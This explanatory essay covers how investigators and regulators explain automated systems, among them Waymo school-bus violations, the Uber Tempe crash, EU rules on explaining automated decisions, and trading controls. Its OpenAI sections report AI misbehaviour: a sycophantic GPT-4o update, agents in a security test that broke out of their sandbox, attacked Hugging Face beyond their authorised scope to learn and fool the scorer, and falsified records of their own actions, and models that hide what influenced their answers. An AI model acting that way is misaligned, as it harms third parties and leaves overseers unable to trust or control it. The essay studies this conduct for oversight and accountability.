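In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and collected data for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transport, told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. There was another on 14 January, involving a bus on a route for children with special needs.

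On 19 December, a Waymo car slowed but did not stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*. Footage of seven of the 22 violations recorded by then showed children. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the district had issued 25 tickets by March.

The recall report had already left some violations unexplained. It links 12 citations to the defect, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December. At least eight must therefore have had another cause, or one that Waymo had not yet established. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. If the first of these happened in May, it came before the August release and cannot have been caused by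 the defect described in the recall.

The Austin count is weak evidence about the repair. If schools were open for six of the eight weeks between 17 November and 14 January, the district's autumn average of 1.5 violations a week would have produced about nine violations had the update changed nothing. If the update had completely removed a defect that caused 12 of every 20 violations, about 3.6 would have remained. The actual number was about six, which falls between these two rough estimates.

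If violations occur independently at a steady rate, there is about a 21% chance of six or fewer after an update that did nothing, and about a 16% chance of six or more after an update that fully removed that one defect. Six violations are therefore about as consistent with a useless update as with one that completely fixed one cause among several. The number of Waymo cars in Austin may also have changed, which would alter both estimates.

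Waymo may have suspected another cause, that its cars could not tell whether a bus's lights were flashing. In its statement to FOX 7 Austin, the company said that the December session had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions". Changing the order of priority would fix a car that detects the flashing lights and moves off as a courtesy, but not one that fails to detect them. However, the session may have been a precaution, and the recall report mentions other, unspecified improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses.

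### The regulator asks about the remedy

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the recall had fixed the problem. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency found that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy and aims to identify what caused them. A query can lead to a demand for another recall, but opening one does not mean the agency has found that the repair failed.

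Most of the incidents could have come after the remedy even if the cars had not got worse, because the faulty release was in general use for about two months and nearly a year had passed since. For example, with 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the following twelve, 60% would have come after the remedy even though the monthly rate had fallen by three quarters. The real totals might show whether the cars got worse, but NHTSA has marked them as confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post about the filing.

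Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. An incident may not lead to a citation, and nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed the claim. If true, it is much better evidence of improvement than anything Waymo offered in the winter. Schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between March and early November. At even half a violation a week, the chance of none in that time is e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000.

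So unless the police became less strict, something probably changed after the winter. Waymo may have updated the software again, given its staff better instructions or kept its cars away from bus routes. Any of these would make schoolchildren safer, but none would show that the recall report's diagnosis was complete. The improvement came months after the remedy, which suggests the remedy was not enough.

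Outsiders cannot tell from the public record whether Waymo understood the cause. The company may have traced every incident to a specific fault and repaired the faults one by one. Or it may have linked the violations to the August release by comparing dates, changed a priority, and waited to see whether they stopped. An incomplete repair wouldn't be unusual, since new attackers got around the repairs to KataGo.

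In a letter of 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each incident, the paths the software had planned for the car and predicted for others, and a short explanation of each decision that led to a possible violation. Where the behaviour was "not fully interpretable" from this material, Waymo was to add further views of what had influenced the software. NHTSA also asked how often each car had met a stopped school bus, what tests Waymo had run and what changes it had later made. Waymo's answers do not appear to be public.

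### A wrong answer from a person

The violation of 12 January 2026 needs a separate explanation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Just before 8 a.m., in clear weather, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of an Austin street to pick up students. The car was the first vehicle to stop.

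Three other vehicles then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car's software sent a question to a remote assistant, an employee who advises the cars when a situation is unclear: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed while the car waited. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

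The School Bus Fleet headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further than the NTSB did. The agency had opened its investigation on 23 January and had not yet determined a probable cause. Its preliminary account doesn't include what the assistant could see, how long they had to decide or why they answered as they did.

Still, human decisions also contributed to what happened in this case. The car stopped when it should have, and its software requested help when help was useful. Someone who understood every parameter in the car's networks might have predicted the stop and the request, but not the human assistant's answer. Waymo had also decided that one person's answer was enough to send a car past a bus. It could have required a second opinion or programmed the software to wait whenever there was doubt, though cars would then sometimes block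 a street for no reason. Anyone can judge these procedural choices without looking inside a network.

The software may have been at fault as well as the human. In daylight and good weather, the car apparently could not tell from its own cameras that a bus with strobing red lights and two extended stop arms had active signals. Alternatively, Waymo may have programmed its cars to ask routinely before passing any bus, in which case the question is not evidence of how well they recognise signals.

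The case also makes the number of violations after the remedy harder to interpret. The recall addressed cars that moved off because they calculated they were in the way. If a car moved off because a person told it to, the violation still counts toward the total, but it isn't evidence of whether the remedy worked.

### The comparison with human drivers

When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the November updates had brought performance around school buses to "a level better than human drivers", but he gave no figures to support this. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board had looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the recall report does not include those numbers.

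Human drivers also often pass stopped school buses illegally. Austin's school police told FOX 7 Austin that they had issued more than 7,000 violations that school year, 24 of them to Waymo. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the totals don't show which group does better. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of times it encountered a stopped bus. Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of these encounters a week across the country. The corresponding number for human drivers in Austin would have to come from the bus cameras or traffic counts.

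The police instead compared Waymo with human drivers, about 98% of whom did not receive a second ticket after getting one in the first semester. "The Waymos were not learning," Travis Pickford, the force's assistant chief, told The Texas Tribune. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo because it counts a whole fleet as one driver, and a fleet meets many more buses than a commuter does. But Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all of them, and Waymo can repair them all with one update. A repeated violation after an update is therefore stronger evidence that a fault remains than a second ticket would be for a company with many human drivers.

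Waymo also points out that no collision occurred in these violations, and that its cars' sensors could still detect people as the cars passed a bus. In January 2026 a Waymo car did hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, but the child had run out from behind a double-parked car and the incident apparently didn't involve a bus. Austin and Atlanta had together recorded about 34 violations. By the rule of three, 34 violations without a collision show only that the chance of a collision per violation is probably below about 9%. The sensors may well make the true risk far smaller, but 34 violations are too few to show that.

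Waymo's general safety record is stronger evidence, but it covers all driving. The company claims its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and NPR reports that two independent analyses support its claim to be safer. Encounters with school buses are a tiny part of all driving, so a car can be much safer than a person on average and still be worse around stopped buses, where the people at risk are children who have learned that traffic stops for them.

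### Driving less until the cause is known

Waymo treated two later defects more cautiously. After problems around construction zones, it restricted freeway driving "until the root causes could be identified and appropriately addressed" (Waymo, 2026). It began installing new software on 16 June 2026 and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Another defect could let cars slow down but still drive into standing water on faster roads. While developing a remedy, Waymo limited operations in bad weather and updated the cars' maps, according to a recall letter from NHTSA (2026).

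An operator can therefore limit the harm from a fault before anyone understands it. This supports the reply to Matthias's responsibility gap that people who can't predict a system can still decide where and when to use it. In November, Waymo believed it had fixed the problem in Austin, and the school district was asking it to stop operating for more than eight hours of each school day. Waymo's refusal was easier to defend then than in January, after several more violations with the updated software.

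EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* reports that Waymo has said it will answer NHTSA's questions and favours further talks about how recalls should work for software that changes over time. A recall of a faulty brake part ends when every car has a new part, and anyone can compare the new part with the old one. This is harder with software that a company replaces every few weeks, because the version running when a car passed a stopped school bus in December may no longer be in use when a regulator asks about it.

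### What investigators could reconstruct in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash gives the kind of explanation that is missing for the school bus incidents.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles an hour. The software first labelled her a vehicle. Over the next three seconds, the label switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and then became "bicycle". Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. It therefore kept treating her as standing still or moving along a neighbouring lane, when she was steadily crossing the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian,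 and Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk.

With 1.2 seconds left before the crash, the software calculated that she was in the car's path. Uber's engineers had written a rule that delayed emergency action for one second, because false alarms had made the car brake hard. By the time the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid her. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, and the person Uber employed to watch the road was looking at her phone.

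Investigators could explain this because the software had recorded timestamped labels and predicted paths in terms that people understand. Hand-written rules connected those labels to the steering and brakes, so the investigators could also establish why the software discarded Herzberg's past movement when it gave her a new label, and why it delayed braking. Uber gave them the records and helped interpret them. The investigation took about 20 months, an effort that agencies are more likely to make for a death than for a traffic ticket.

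Investigators could identify the discarded history and the one-second delay from the sequence of labels, without knowing why a trained network mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. Uber later changed both. The explanation of the software did not settle who was to blame. The NTSB named the supervisor's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the supervisor pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

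NHTSA requested records of the same kind from Waymo, with predicted and planned paths lined up against video. If Waymo has them, outsiders can't tell what happened mainly because they can't see the records, and only partly because neural networks are hard to interpret. For a violation caused by the August release, such records could show when the software predicted that a bus was about to move and the car set off. If a trained network made that prediction, explaining why would still require examining the network itself or running many tests with buses.

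## Language models that write out their reasons

Many language models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If this text gave the real cause of each decision, an operator could read it instead of studying the network's parameters. There is reason to doubt that it does, because several of the agents that set prices in simulated markets wrote about retaliation and then did not retaliate.

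Two failures at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, show what written reasoning can add. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model that answers without first writing out its reasoning, and used what it knew about the training to explain the fault. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and investigators could read what the agents had written during the break-in.

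### A reward for pleasing users

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

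OpenAI trains such a model partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that rate each response on things such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

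A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is

R = w × p + (1 − w) × u

where p is the primary signal's rating, u is the rating from user feedback, and w is the weight on the primary signal. A user asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer gets a p of 0.8 and a u of 0.5, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If w is 0.8, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If w drops to 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, although both signals rate both answers exactly as before. With two answers, anyone can work out that the switch comes at a w of two thirds. OpenAI was combining several changes across a vast range of conversations, and each change had looked beneficial individually.

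### Good scores and a feeling that something was off

OpenAI's standard tests before the release generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease, and a week later it called that decision wrong.

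The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and the same kind of feedback had just become part of the reward. If users press thumbs-up for flattery during training, they will probably press it during the test too. Testers of the CoinRun agent had a similar problem as long as every test level had its coin at the right end.

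The release process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. A tester could check for it simply by submitting the same weak business plan twice, once as their own and once as a stranger's, and seeing whether the model's verdict changed. This failure supports the rival view that testing behaviour is enough, because some testers sensed the problem just by talking to the model, without anyone examining the network's internals.

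Explaining the failure was harder. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, it gave a more careful "early assessment" that each of several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data, may have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory of earlier conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company could have tested each change by retraining the model without it, but reported no such comparison in either account, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. OpenAI could end the problem without a confirmed explanation because it still had the old version.

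### A security test and its limits

The July 2026 incident began during an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents can break into software. Each agent received a target program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the instructions allowed agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail.

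OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to find out the most its models could do. It expected the test environment to contain the agents, which were supposed to work separately and without access to the open internet. Instead they found ways to communicate, and about 1,200 exchanged messages. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

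Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people who led the response to a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this activity was. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July.

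The tasks were another warning. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and some of these may have no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Someone who had looked at the earlier results could have identified the unsolved tasks in advance and asked what a very persistent agent would do with one. Even then, it would have been hard to predict that the answer would involve Hugging Face.

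### Looking for a motive in 1,300 transcripts

An agent's "motive" here means the purpose its text gives for what it does next, with no claim about feelings. In July, Fortune (2026) reported the early explanation, which was that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to copy so that they could pass the test.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had over 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

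Many agents already had the right answer before the attack. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which describes a scorer that also checks how an agent obtained its answer. They had obtained theirs in a forbidden way, so they expected to fail and looked for information about the scorer in order to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so an agent could have submitted its answer and passed. OpenAI notes that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

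An investigator with only a record of actions would have seen agents that had correct answers attack an unrelated company. Knowing the objective and the true scoring rule would have made the attack more puzzling, since it served neither. The agents attacked because of a false assumption, which the investigators found in the agents' text.

The text also rules out the possibility that the agents simply misunderstood their instructions. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's infrastructure). Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Such statements are fairly credible because they reflect badly on the agent. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which sent an alert.

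### How firm the finding is

METR's figures on motive come from 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. 97 of them showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts, so at least 86 showed both interests. METR also had each agent classified by its main motive, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

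OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts overlap considerably. METR says the motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might want another agent's records either to copy a solution or to see how it had been scored.

A language model did the sorting, and the investigators had little time to check it. They could hardly have read all the transcripts themselves. METR describes most of them as very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Even if each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, reading one at 250 words a minute would take 50 hours. Reading 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years.

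The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was analysing, which could make the agents look better than they were. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis, but were not confident they would have detected one. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified parts of the record of their own actions, although METR found only small and obvious trials of this. Readers outside OpenAI have even less evidence, because the company limited METR to quoting thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning word for word, and METR had to paraphrase the rest.

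Researchers could have tested the finding about motive by running the same agents again in a sealed environment, telling some of them that the scorer checks only the answer, and seeing whether those agents stopped looking for information about the scorer. But METR had no access to the main model, and OpenAI had closed it to its own researchers after the incident. The investigators could read what the agents wrote but could not change one circumstance and observe the effect. Dou and colleagues had used that method to distinguish the two mechanisms in their simulated markets.

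### Models that use a hint without mentioning it

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether two models' written reasoning mentioned what had influenced their answers. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, once plainly and once with a hint that pointed to one of the answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. If a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had probably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint.

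Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Someone who read the reasoning to learn why the model had changed its answer would usually have found a wrong or at least incomplete explanation.

The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose it more than 99% of the time, but in most of these settings they mentioned the hint in their reasoning in less than 2% of cases. This is closer to the July incident, because the models had learned to exploit the way they were scored.

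OpenAI's agents may have written so openly about fooling the scorer partly because their task was long. A model can follow a hint on a multiple-choice question without mentioning it, but an agent that works for days has to keep track of a plan, and much of that plan will be in its text. METR also noticed that agents tried to falsify records of their actions but did not appear to try to change their written reasoning. Its researchers were unsure why, but they suggest that the agents may have learned in training that they did not need to hide their reasoning from a scorer, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on that text. If so, this openness could disappear if a company trained its models differently.

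Monitorability, the degree to which someone can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing, may already be decreasing. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. The month before, OpenAI had promised to put much more computing power into monitoring written reasoning. Such monitoring can still be useful, but a monitor that performed well on earlier models may miss more in Astra.

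### The case for reading it anyway

An agent's written reasoning can help investigators even when it is incomplete. If an agent writes that it is about to do something forbidden, that is a good reason to investigate, though innocent text proves little. In a post archived by the newsletter The Code, one of the investigators of the July incident claims a "pretty good aggregate understanding" of the agents' reasoning on some important topics, but warns that such investigations look likely to get harder.

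A reader who looks at many cases together can still find a habit in text that often leaves out the cause of a single decision. Suppose a model follows a forbidden hint 20 times, with a 25% chance each time that it mentions the hint. The chance of at least one mention is 1 − 0.75^20, or 99.7%. If the chance each time is 2%, the chance of at least one mention falls to 33%, so a reader would need many more cases. The calculation assumes that the omissions are independent. If a model never mentions a particular kind of hint, reading more of its text will not help. Investigators would then have to rely on tests of behaviour or on tools that read the internals, such as those that helped teams find the hidden objective in Anthropic's audit.

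OpenAI also reviewed the reasoning text from an earlier training run that had contributed to the research model. It found that the model had increasingly probed its surroundings for shortcuts as training went on. Some of these shortcuts earned rewards, which made them more likely in future. In its technical report, OpenAI says this contributed to what happened in July. Investigators were thus able to use the reasoning text to find a possible cause in the training that the agents themselves had not described.

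The report also claims that OpenAI's current system for monitoring written reasoning, had it been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company improved its monitoring for these kinds of behaviour after studying the incident, and METR did not check the claim. A better test would be an incident that the monitor's developers had never seen.

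Staff also have to act on an alert. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to agents exchanging messages in an ExploitGym evaluation. According to OpenAI, the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

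## What courts and regulators require when a firm cannot explain its system

OpenAI could have stopped its test in June 2026 without knowing why the agents were exchanging messages. Much of the law on automated trading likewise relies on controls that work whether or not anyone understands the program. Firms must test their programs, limit what the programs can do and be able to switch them off. But when a program makes a decision about a person, such as refusing credit, European law gives that person a right to an explanation.

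### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. The customer, whom the courts call CK, wanted to know how the firm had reached that result.

Her claim rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. When a fully automated decision significantly affects someone, the GDPR entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court had ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it. A scoring firm can therefore owe a customer this information even when another company turned the customer down.

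The facts of CK's case come from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The firm told CK her score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already met its obligation. CK went to court again. The judges in Vienna noticed that the score the firm had disclosed to her indicated very good credit, which did not fit the refusal.

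They appointed an expert, who listed what the firm should disclose: the data about CK, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also asked for scores the firm had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check its account. This list would only work for a formula that someone could write down, so the obstacle in CK's case was apparently secrecy, not a network that nobody could read.

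### What the firm had to tell her

The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow them. The complexity of the calculations did not excuse the firm from this duty. The Court suggested that the judges in Vienna might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

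A firm can state which changes to the inputs would have changed a decision, even if it does not understand the network that made it. It changes one input, runs the network again and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose a lender accepts applicants who score at least 50, and an applicant scores 42. The lender finds that she would have scored 50 with €8,000 more income or four more years at her address, and 52 if she had lived in another district. All three statements are true, so a lender that would rather not discuss districts could truthfully mention only her income. However, a strict judge might read the Court's wording as covering everything that would have made a difference.

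These statements are more useful than a list of parameters to someone who wants to contest a refusal. But they do not explain why the network counts the district against an applicant, and they may not hold for the next applicant, because the effect of one input can depend on all the others. An engineer repairing the system, or a regulator trying to predict how it would treat next year's applicants, would need to know more.

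Courts and regulators can also accept a wrong explanation. Firms sometimes fit a short, readable formula to a network's past decisions and take the reasons from the formula. A formula that agrees with the network in 95 of 100 cases predicts the opposite decision in the other five. Even when they agree, the formula may rely on a different input from the network, as in the example of the heating controller's two thermometers. The Court's words "actually applied" rule out such an explanation in principle, but a judge who only compares the stated reason with the outcome would have no grounds for rejecting it. To detect the error, someone would have to change the input given as the reason and see whether the network's decision changed.

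In CK's case, the firm's account plainly contradicted the outcome, so that test was not needed. The Court held that if the rating behind the refusal differed from the score the firm gave CK, the firm had to explain the difference.

### Secrets that only a judge may see

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business secret, which supported the firm's position. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law does not allow such a general rule. A firm that claims secrecy must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interest against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list.

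This gives someone outside the firm a chance to check whether its explanation is true, but how useful that is depends on what the authority can do with the material. A judge with an expert can check a formula in an afternoon. An expert given the parameters of a large network would have to run tests on it, and would most need permission to submit invented applicants.

### The right in the AI Act, and when it starts

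The EU AI Act's *Article 86* creates a further right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of "high-risk" systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. A person can invoke the right if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

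The organisation that uses the system must then explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right that CK used, this right also covers decisions an employee makes using a score. It applies only where EU law does not already grant the same right, so someone in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR.

A bank might answer that the score counted for most of the decision and that the loan officer saw no reason to depart from it. That describes the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but the applicant still doesn't know why the score was low. It is unclear from the article's wording whether this answer would be enough.

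It is now less clear when the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act takes effect. The Act originally set 2 August 2026. A package of amendments adopted that summer, the Digital Omnibus, moved the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date for Annex III. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general starting date did not change, and Article 86 is in a different chapter from the duties on high-risk systems. A lawyer could therefore argue that the right already exists. The more cautious reading is that nobody can rely on it before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that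 make a system high-risk do not yet apply.

Li could not have used this right against Tyndaris over K1 in any case, because the EU does not currently class AI that trades on financial markets as high-risk, and the article was not written to address harms like a company's trading losses.

### Limits on what a program can do

Trading rules mostly regulate the orders a program sends. In the US, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear mistaken based on their price or size. The broker must control these limits itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. The SEC enforced this rule against Knight Capital.

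In the EU, a European Commission regulation known as RTS 6 sets out the systems and controls that firms need for algorithmic trading. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, reviewed firms' controls in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. It found that most firms had the controls, but they were "not always robust". ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) is not binding, but it describes what ESMA thinks the binding rules require.

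A firm must test a program before using it and again after any change that may alter its behaviour. ESMA counts retraining a machine-learning component as such a change and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large untested change. The firm must also check that its systems can handle twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

For each instrument it trades, the firm needs limits on the price, value and volume of orders, on the number of messages it sends, and on how often a strategy can repeat itself without a person stepping in. ESMA calls the compulsory limits hard blocks, which a trader must not be able to override or avoid by splitting an order. It also recommends soft blocks, which are set lower and warn the trader first. When a program splits a parent order into child orders, ESMA expects the firm to compare the running total of the child orders with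 the parent order to catch possible loops, a check that Knight's software had lost.

While a program trades, both the trader and an independent risk team must monitor it, and the firm must have a "kill functionality" that can cancel the program's orders immediately. This helps only if somebody decides to use it, and the firm still holds whatever the program has already bought. In Knight's case, that was several billion dollars of shares.

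The attraction of a limit is that its effect can be worked out in advance. If a firm never lets a program hold more than €50 million of shares, and the price falls by 4% before the firm can sell them, the loss is

€50 million × 0.04 = €2 million

at most, whatever the program predicted and for whatever reason. The firm still has to guess the 4%, and in a crash that guess may be far too low. But this is a question about the market, which reading the program would not answer either.

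ESMA applies this reasoning to firms in which a neural network or another learned system produces a trading signal and a conventional program turns the signal into orders, often without human intervention. These firms should consider the full range of signals the learned system might produce when they set their limits.

### Harms that stay within the limits

Order limits would not have caught the Q-learning programs of Dou and colleagues, which profited by trading less. Limits can also fail when many firms obey them at once, as the automatic pauses did in the 2010 flash crash. ESMA lets each firm choose its own thresholds, based partly on its appetite for risk. A firm knows roughly how much it can afford to lose, but it has less reason to care about losses to others.

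A limit would not have helped CK. A lender could cap how many people its system refuses each day, but nobody would know from the cap which refusals were wrong. Limits work best where harm grows with something countable, such as shares or euros. A single unfair refusal is an ordinary event for the lender, but the person refused needs a reason she can dispute.

### Regulators who want some understanding too

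ESMA relies on more than limits. RTS 6 requires a firm's compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how its trading programs work. From this ESMA concludes that the programs "should be explainable" and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their programs' decisions. This conclusion goes well beyond the rule, because someone can understand in general that a network forecasts prices from recent trades without being able to say why it forecast a rise on a particular morning. The rule requires only general understanding, so a firm could probably comply by describing the network's inputs, purpose and test results.

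The International Organisation of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of market regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI on 25 May 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026) describes the toolkit as non-binding and as covering systems from older forms of machine learning to AI agents. A law-firm bulletin on Mondaq cites the toolkit's warning that when a system is complex or hard to interpret, people may struggle to notice unintended behaviour and to "diagnose the root causes of incidents".

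The second half of that warning fits the cases better than the first. People found the faults in KataGo and in Waymo's cars by watching them, but have struggled to establish the causes. Knight's developers had specified every rule in their software and still did not foresee what it would do, although the bulletin contrasts generative AI with traditional software, which it says developers understand because they specify the rules.

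IOSCO also asks supervisors to consider how much control people have over a system. In order of increasing autonomy, the system may only make recommendations that a person can use or ignore, act only if a person approves, act unless a person objects, or act alone, as VWM wanted K1 to do. IOSCO cautions that people who oversee AI may rely on it too much. Oversight can also fail because a person wrongly overrules the software, as the Waymo employee did by telling a car that a school bus had no active signals when the software's uncertainty was justified.

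US bank regulators have begun to ask for less. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends that experts who are independent enough to object should challenge a bank's models, and that banks compare the models' outputs with what later happened. If nobody can assess the theory behind a model, it suggests "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

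The guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The behaviour of these systems is the hardest to foresee, so they are arguably where banks most need advice. The guidance also leaves out rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it, so it would not cover a program like Knight's order router even if a bank ran it. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also announced the guidance, said that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the kinds they had left out.

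### Someone to answer for the system

A firm cannot escape any of these rules by blaming a supplier. ESMA holds a firm fully responsible for complying with the trading rules even when it trades with someone else's program, and expects the firm to be able to stop the program without the supplier's consent. A manager in Tyndaris's position could not pass those duties to the company that built its system. How the manager and its client should share a loss still depends on their contract.

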